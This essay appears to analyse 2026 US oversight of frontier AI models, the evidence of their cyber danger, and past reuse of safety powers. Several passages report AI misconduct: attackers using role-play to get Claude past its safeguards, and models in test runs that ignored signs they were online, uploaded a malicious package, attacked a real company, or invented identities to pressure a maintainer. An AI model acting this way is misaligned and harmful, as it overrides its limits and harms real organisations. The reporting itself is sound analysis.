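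Neither officials nor companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman said so in early September. A month later, Conner's Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to foreign testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

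### From a framework to a pledge

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with the president at the White House. Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order. Trump described the accord as self-policing, and none of the four layers requires a company to show a model to the government before release.

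The signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. He chose the name because he had told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by early February 2027.

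Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines for the pledge. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will keep its models from getting into systems they shouldn't. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and a board committee should have met to review compliance, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026). These are still the companies' own promises about supervising themselves, and they don't give officials a say over a particular launch. But officials helped to set the deadlines, which makes these promises easier for them to enforce informally than the one-page accord was.

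### Does the label fit?

Ball predicted in early June that the order would create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and by 26 June he thought events had proved him right, as he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for less regulation, described the framework in nearly the same words. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Conner also wrote the Lawfare analysis, so the two pieces are not independent. Still, the three men rarely agree about the administration's actions.

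Under a licensing system, a company must ask before it acts, officials can refuse, acting without permission brings a penalty, and the company can usually appeal. By these standards, "licensing" describes June and July 2026 fairly well, but it is harder to prove for the months since.

The order doesn't require companies to ask permission before releasing a model. The best argument against calling the review a licence is that developers were already submitting models before anyone could have forced them to. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined in May 2026. Both dates precede the order and the shutdown, so a company's participation in testing isn't evidence of coercion by itself.

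In June, though, officials were pressing Meta, the last holdout, to agree to "voluntary" review, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Meta said it hoped to sign soon. It had held out for weeks without any public penalty, whereas a company that needed a licence could not have sold its product without one.

For Anthropic, however, coordination is close to mandatory, because it promised to coordinate on future models to get the June controls lifted, and Commerce can reimpose them. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company can't learn from them.

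Companies may also cooperate because they benefit. Just Security argues that the largest developers gain the government's endorsement and help write the rules, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. The law firm A&O Shearman advised clients to approach agencies early to be well placed for "trusted-partner designation". This motive could explain cooperation even without a threat, and it fits Altman's cheerful tone in July at least as well as fear does.

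The order lets the NSA's director declare a model covered, but it gives officials no power to refuse a release. Officials still opposed the wider release of Mythos in April and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June, and both times the company went along at first. Both restrictions were partial and temporary. There is no public case of officials permanently keeping a new model off the market, but because reviews are secret, a developer could have dropped or weakened a model without anyone outside knowing.

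The order contains no penalty for a developer that releases a model over the government's objections. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently do so, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. The closest test came on 12 June, when Anthropic declined to withdraw its models voluntarily and received a binding order the same day. Those models were already on sale, so the episode doesn't show how the government would respond to an unapproved launch. Kessler's reminder at the July hearing that BIS has tools to use makes defying officials look risky, and no developer is publicly known to have launched a model after they asked it to wait.

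This arrangement is in one way harsher than a licence, because a licence holder can normally rely on its licence. Anthropic let officials try to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Commerce still forced the model off the market three days after release.

**Can a company appeal?** Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge. The company also can't show that it met the standard. Ball's main complaint in June was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

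The administration's case for secrecy has some merit here. If the NSA published the level of hacking ability that worries it, foreign developers and criminals would learn what its testers look for. Developers might also train their models to score just below that level, a risk that one startup founder raised with Axios. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details should stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The AI Diffusion Rule did publish its threshold, but that was a quantity of computation, which reveals nothing about how the government tests for hacking. The comparison therefore supports publishing the rules of the process more than the test scores.

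Secrecy about the process also weakens the administration's own defence, because officials refuse to release the text that could show the framework to be voluntary. Conner worries that a president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while its competitor's went on sale. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and he allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But a company or party might never find out that officials had treated it unfairly.

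## How strong was the evidence of danger?

Secrecy about the government's tests matters more because the public evidence, though plentiful and sometimes alarming, doesn't settle whether these models were dangerous. That depends on several separate questions, and people often treat a strong answer to one as an answer to the rest. They include what a model can do with its safeguards off (its capability), how much it helps an attacker beyond the tools already available (its added help), how likely somebody is to misuse it, and how strong the remaining safeguards are. A model can be excellent at breaking into networks and still give an attacker little added help because a rival product does it equally well.

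### What the tests measured

The best-documented outside tests of Mythos come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to gain full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

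Those figures describe an early version. In May, AISI reported that a newer one finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it was inside their networks, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. The finding is still serious because many organisations are weakly defended.

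Mythos improved on earlier models much more clearly at turning flaws into working attacks, called exploits, than at finding the flaws. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the June order. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

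The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had given its partners free use of the model, so they may have found more because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantage was that it wasted less of its users' time.

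This distinction matters for the events of June because, apart from the disputed test scripts, Amazon's report was about finding and fixing flaws, which is where Mythos-class models add the least.

In July AISI and CAISI, the US testing centre, compared the strongest American models with a Chinese one, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe result, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 never did. It completed another test, "The Last Ones", once in ten attempts, but four closed models on public sale had also completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those scores measure capability and are a poor guide to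 what an ordinary customer could get. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its own safeguards in place.

The attack on HAWK is evidence of a different skill. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of mathematics, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according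 to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Anyone with the expertise can check this result, because Anthropic published code that runs the attack. Leiden University, which helped to design HAWK, acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's other result that day, an attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, took two researchers nearly a month to verify. An outside review, Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls the two results "very different in quality". Neither affects any system in use. The HAWK result is therefore strong evidence of capability but not of present danger. It is also an example of defence, since the model found the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme.

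### What attackers did, and what the models did

The clearest case of misuse came about half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. In September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to an espionage campaign. The attackers had deceived Claude with extended role-playing, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. RUSI, relying on Anthropic's account, says a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with custom software built around it, to automate most of the campaign against about 30 targets.

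If Anthropic's account is right, states will misuse commercial models, and role-playing was enough to get past the safeguards of 2025. The account is weaker evidence for restricting the newest models, because the attackers succeeded with an ordinary one. Anthropic also caught them because the model ran on its own servers, and nobody could have monitored a downloaded model that way. Attackers have used downloaded models as well. Researchers at Dream reported in August that open-source AI agents had carried out an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

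Some break-ins in 2026 involved no malicious user. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during testing several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

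In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that its models had explained away signs that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

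AISI had an incident of its own in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

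These incidents show that the models can get into some real systems, which no simulation could prove. They are poor evidence about the likelihood of deliberate misuse, since nobody was trying to misuse the models, and about the safeguards on public products, which the testers had switched off. According to Anthropic's own test, the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

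The incidents also can't justify the June order after the fact. Anthropic didn't find its cases until July, and an export control aimed at foreign users would not have applied to tests that the company ran itself. The order would have prevented AISI's incident, but only by keeping a British government tester from examining the model.

The flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, are the best test so far of what happens when AI exposes a weakness that many systems share. On 21 October 2026 PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell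 postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation.

The episode is good evidence that AI can find serious flaws in software that much of the web relies on. It is some evidence that defenders can cope when they move first. It is not evidence that Mythos is special, because other companies' models found the flaws.

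No catastrophe has followed so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks before that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become freely downloadable in April. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that he considered comparable, had been available for over a month with little visible damage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by this view but admits that October's run of critical flaws made him nervous about it. A month without visible damage is weak evidence, because spies try to stay hidden and because GLM-5.3 was not in fact as good as Mythos at exploitation.

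### When does withdrawing a model protect anyone?

A model's marginal risk is the harm attackers can do with it beyond what they could do without it. Withdrawing the model prevents only that additional harm, and only until attackers can get an equally good substitute.

Whether a model has an equal depends on the skill tested. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% by Z.ai's own figures, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI thinks the strongest models have nearly reached the limit of that benchmark, so the tie means little. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

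The same problem affected comparisons between American models. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, as matching Mythos. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the early Mythos Preview. But the version Anthropic's partners used succeeded twice as often. So if Anthropic's tests were right, on 12 June attackers could already buy a model that was equally good at the narrow task in Amazon's report, though probably not at the most difficult exploitation.

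In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for Epoch AI in October that GLM-5.3 performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, even a closed model with no equal at release would be matched six to seven months later by an open-weight model that attackers could use and nobody could withdraw.

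The value of this delay depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in the meantime. Suppose 450 serious flaws are unfixed and maintainers who can use the model fix 45 a month, numbers similar to the backlog and pace of Project Glasswing's first seven weeks. Suppose also that maintainers without the model would fix 30 a month, which is a guess, and that attackers can exploit every open flaw as soon as they have an equally good model.

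| What happens to the model | When attackers have an equal one | Flaws still open then |
|---|---|---|
| It stays on public sale | At once | 450 |
| Only vetted defenders may use it until open-weight models catch up | After 6 to 7 months | 135 to 180 |
| Nobody may use it until open-weight models catch up | After 6 to 7 months | 240 to 270 |
| Nobody may use it for 18 days, then it returns to sale | After 18 days | 432 |
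| Nobody may use it for 18 days, but a rival sells an equal model | At once | 450 |

With a rival on sale, attackers can switch to it, so the order protects nobody. It also slows repairs. After 18 days, maintainers would have fixed 18 flaws instead of 27. They could reduce that loss by switching to the rival too, but the order would still protect nobody.

The real lag could be shorter or longer than Epoch AI's estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These estimates are similar but not fully independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tests. AISI also warns that its result doesn't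 predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that takes them longer, restricting the best closed models gains more time than the table suggests.

Two weeks after the order, Uren (2026) took the opposite view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that nobody could confine these abilities to benign users. Uren thought the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had reached the same conclusion. This is probably right over a year or two, but Uren overlooks the hundreds of flaws that defenders could fix in six months.

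Open-weight substitutes also come with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If the withdrawal of a monitored service pushes an attacker to a downloaded model, the attacker may end up with a slightly weaker tool and no monitoring.

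### Is a short delay worth having?

Officials could fairly reply that averages count all flaws equally, while maintainers can fix the most dangerous ones first. If 15 of the 450 flaws in the example were in hospitals or power stations, maintainers could fix all 15 within 18 days, even without the model. A short delay could then prevent most of the harm while closing only a small share of the flaws.

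For this to work, attackers must have no equal model in the meantime, and maintainers must know which flaws to fix. By Anthropic's account, Lutnick's June letter gave no details of the concern, so it gave maintainers nothing to patch. The fixes also have to reach users. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The attacks need only one click from the victim. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is, leaving users worse off until they install the update.

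A better defence of the June delay is that it gave experts time to find out whether attackers could widen the bypass. Pausing for a few days to check is reasonable if it does little harm, but this argument weakens with each day the delay continues after the check is complete.

The pause also had a downside for defenders. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems to prepare. Anthropic used the gap this way in April, when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, but the June order took the newer models away from defenders and attackers alike. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had claimed that the latest models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weak points) in under three weeks. If so, 18 days without such a model could set a defender back by most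 of a year's testing. But Palo Alto Networks sells security, and its claim also covered OpenAI's models, so many defenders could have switched to those.

The security firm Hacktron now tests open-weight models for its own work, partly because a government may put an American model under export control. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini call reliance on frontier models "risky", though they complain more about hidden restrictions that developers add themselves.

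### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The most frightening claim about Mythos 5 is also among the hardest to assess. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, had reported that the model got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours during a controlled test, according to Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*. If that is accurate, it answers the question AISI left open, because the agency's systems are presumably among the best defended. But the claim reached the public third-hand. Outsiders don't know what access the model started with, whether anyone was defending the systems, what counted as getting in, or whether GPT-5.5 could have done the same, and any of these details could make the result unremarkable.

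The evidence behind the order was also hard to examine. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had given only "verbal evidence" of a possible bypass, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The company could run that report's tasks on rival models, but if it had guessed wrong about the report, the comparison would be irrelevant to what officials feared. Some officials reportedly found that report misleading, which suggests that the guess was right, but a company shouldn't have to guess which claim it is answering.

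Oral evidence has no fixed text to test. A speaker can reword the claim after someone rebuts it, and two listeners may honestly remember different versions. Classified evidence does have a text, but outsiders can't read it to correct its mistakes. Brito and Watkins saw this problem in the claims about Iraq, and it can arise without any dishonesty.

Officials have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a bypass shows people how to use it, and revealing intelligence about who wants a model may expose a source. Those reasons justify withholding the method and the source, but not whether a model on sale elsewhere can do the same thing. The government can publish such comparisons when it chooses to. About a month after officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, its joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July with the scores of leading American models included.

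## When have safety powers outside AI been used for other purposes?

When officials keep their evidence of a danger secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the resulting power still serves its original purpose. This problem long predates AI. American and British authorities have found other uses for tools built to fight terrorism and child abuse. In Singapore, police gained access to data that people gave for public health, and in China, reports meant to help fix software appear to have reached the intelligence services. Sometimes officials have backed down instead, as the US government did over two earlier controls on software.

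### Phone records and secret searches

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 of the Act let the FBI ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to order a business to hand over records relevant to an authorised investigation of terrorism or spying. Senator Jon Kyl later defended it as a modest step, arguing that if investigators could use such techniques against money launderers and drug dealers, they should be able to use them against terrorists too.

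From May 2006 the NSA used orders under section 215 to collect nearly all the call records of certain phone companies every day. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anybody said. The orders gave a new legal basis to a programme that the agency had run since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. Analysts could search the database only with a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then follow that number's contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further. If every phone had been in touch with 100 others, a single search could reach about a million phones.

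The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, then reviewed it with access to classified files. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman told a House committee that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

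The board also concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the statute let only the FBI obtain records. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of this analysis.

The board found no evidence that the NSA had used the records for anything except counterterrorism, so this is an imperfect example of function creep. The power did expand, though, from collecting records about a suspect to collecting records about nearly everyone.

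A federal appeals court in New York examined that growth in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). The government argued that the whole database was relevant because a future search of it might turn up something relevant. The judges replied that the same reasoning would let officials collect everybody's financial and medical records, and that such a large change needed "a clearer signal from Congress". The government also pointed out that Congress had renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without altering it. This did not persuade the judges, because the public had known nothing about the programme and the House intelligence committee had not shared the 2011 briefing paper with other members.

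Court approval had not prevented any of this. The secret court renewed the programme roughly every ninety days and heard only from the government. Former judges of that court told the board they were comfortable hearing only from the government on individual warrants but would have liked to hear opposing views on whole programmes.

Congress ended bulk collection partly because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which forced a vote. The Congressional Research Service noted the deadline in *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* when the appeals court ruled that May. The USA Freedom Act, passed in June, expressly barred the government from using Section 215 for bulk collection, according to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The act also created a narrower replacement for phone records, which led to one significant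 investigation between 2015 and 2019 (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*).

Section 213 of the same Act made a much smaller change to the law, but its use spread much further. It allows delayed-notice searches, in which agents search a home or business secretly and tell the owner afterwards. The Justice Department had urged Congress to pass it so that investigators could work without "tipping off terrorists". The digital-rights group EFF took the following figures from the federal courts' annual reports, for years ending 30 September.

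| Year | Requests | For drug cases | For terrorism cases | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 | 0.9% |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 | 31 | 0.5% |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 | 0.5% |

These totals are well above other counts of new warrants, so they appear to include extensions of earlier ones. Drug cases have made up most requests ever since, including 71% of 19,478 new requests in the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020* and 72% of 16,987 in its *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Judges denied 16 requests in 2020 and 73 in 2023.

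*The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) gives two reasons not to read the figures as a plain case of a terrorism power drifting into drug policing. First, the reports probably mix secret searches of buildings with the tracking of phones and cars and the collection of emails, so they don't show how often agents secretly enter homes. Second, the Justice Department and the bill's supporters said that section 213 merely wrote into law what judges already allowed in ordinary criminal cases. Congress never limited it to terrorism, so officials broke no legal restriction by using it against drug dealers, although anyone who believed the department's argument about terrorists would not have expected that use.

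Congress has left the power in place. When it renewed the Act in 2005, it required the courts to report every year on how agents use these warrants, as the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* describes. People outside government know what share of the warrants are for terrorism cases only because of this requirement.

### A filter for child abuse images

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to stop its customers from reaching child abuse images. No law required BT to do this. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, supplied the list of addresses to block. Other providers adopted the list, and by 2009 it covered 98.6% of British internet connections.

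People saw at once the risk that Cleanfeed would be put to other uses. McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, recalls a briefing from the time in which a BT director told other internet companies not to worry, because BT "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great, and because copyright holders were unlikely to choose BT to sue.

Six Hollywood studios asked the High Court to order BT to block Newzbin2, a website that helped its members assemble pirated films from files on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They applied under a section of British copyright law that allows such orders. The studios had already won an order against an earlier version of the site, which then moved out of the court's reach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A film-industry representative said they chose BT because it was the largest internet provider and already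 had the technology to block sites.

Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios in the High Court on 28 July 2011, in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and others -v- British Telecommunications PLC* (2011). He reasoned that the order was clear and feasible because it concerned "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose", and BT had not suggested that the cost was excessive. In October he gave BT 14 days to apply that system, Cleanfeed, to Newzbin2 at its own expense. The order, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *BT given 14 days to block access to Newzbin2*, also covered any other address used mainly to reach the site.

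The court's legal power came from copyright law, not from child protection. Cleanfeed mattered because it removed BT's practical objections. McIntyre argues that it also deprived BT of two legal defences: that there was no clear basis for a blocking system, and that BT's duties would be uncertain. The studios might have won without Cleanfeed, but they would have had to persuade a judge that a large provider could build a filter at a reasonable price.

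In *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014), Arnold referred to a series of earlier blocking orders for copyright. He then ordered providers to block websites selling counterfeit goods, although Parliament had written no equivalent power for trademarks.

Two rules limited the spread of site blocking. First, rights holders have to convince a judge before a provider must block a site. The Independent's *Internet providers must not become copyright cops* argued that BT therefore had reason to be pleased with its defeat in 2011, because it would not have to decide for itself which sites broke the law. Second, the UK Supreme Court ruled in the Cartier case in 2018 that rights holders must pay for the blocking they request, as ISPreview reported. That gives them some reason to request less of it.

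### Contact tracing in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones running the app, and later small tokens for people without one, exchanged coded Bluetooth signals and recorded which other devices had been nearby. Ministers assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a home affairs minister, told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The government changed the privacy statement on the TraceTogether website the same day. The police needed no new law, because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let them demand almost any document or record for an investigation, and nothing exempted the app. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the firmest assurance, told Parliament that he hadn't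 thought of the Code when he gave it.

By then about 78% of residents were using the app or a token. The police had used the data only once, in a murder investigation, but people were alarmed that a minister's good-faith assurance had turned out to have no legal force.

On 2 February 2021 Singapore's Parliament passed a law that overrides the Criminal Procedure Code for contact-tracing data. The police may now use the data only to investigate seven kinds of serious crime, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping and rape. An official who misuses it faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both.

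This limited the police, who could previously have asked for the data in a shoplifting case. But it protected users less than ministers had originally promised, because Parliament had now approved police use that the ministers had said would not happen. The change applied to citizens who had installed the app in 2020 because of that promise, whether or not they agreed to it.

### China's 48-hour rule

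Chinese regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021 require companies to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. They also restrict what researchers may publish before a fix exists. The stated purpose is to get flaws fixed and prevent careless disclosure. Governments elsewhere also collect reports of software flaws for this reason. But 48 hours is usually too short to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry will often hold details of flaws that attackers could still exploit.

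Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the path of the reports in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The industry ministry's database shares information with China's national computer emergency centre, which passes reports to partner organisations. One is the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Others include a university and a security company that researchers have linked to earlier hacking by the Chinese military.

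This is good evidence that the intelligence services can read the reports, but not that they have used any particular reported flaw in an attack. Microsoft came closer to that claim in 2022, when it said the new rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. But it inferred this from timing, and better detection could also explain the increase.

The Chinese government takes the reporting duty seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software, and told Log4j's American maintainers. The industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with the company for six months, reportedly because Alibaba had not told the ministry promptly.

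No court or legislature is known to have narrowed the rule. This may not be a case of reuse, because the drafters may have intended from the beginning to give the flaws to intelligence officers, which would make the stated purpose a pretext. Nobody outside the Chinese government has the documents that would settle the question. The distinction makes little difference to a company deciding whether to comply, because the data goes to the same places either way.

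### Emergency economic powers and tariffs

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 for use against foreign threats, and presidents have used it mainly for sanctions. It also lets them "regulate" imports in a declared emergency, but it does not mention tariffs.

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. No president had used it to impose tariffs since Congress passed it nearly five decades earlier. Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues (2026), in *The Supreme Court Update*, list the initial rates as 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10% on most Chinese goods, and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. By the end of 2025 importers had paid well over $100 billion in these tariffs.

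The drug tariffs were at least connected to a foreign danger that the public recognised. The connection was weaker for trade deficits, which the United States had run every year since the 1970s. Declaring an emergency let the president use a power over ordinary trade policy that the Constitution gives to Congress.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended these tariffs on 20 February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorise them. The decision upheld a lower court's ruling against both sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

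Part of the reasoning rested on the major questions doctrine. Courts normally look for the best reading of a statute. Under the doctrine, when the government claims a power of vast economic or political importance, especially one that nobody had previously found in an old law, a plausible reading is not enough. The government must point to clear authorisation from Congress, because legislators rarely give away such large decisions in vague words. The Court had used the doctrine against President Obama's plan to cut power-station emissions and President Biden's plan to cancel student debt. The *Clapper* judges reasoned in much the same way in 2015, when they ruled that the ordinary word "relevant" did not authorise a nationwide database of phone records.

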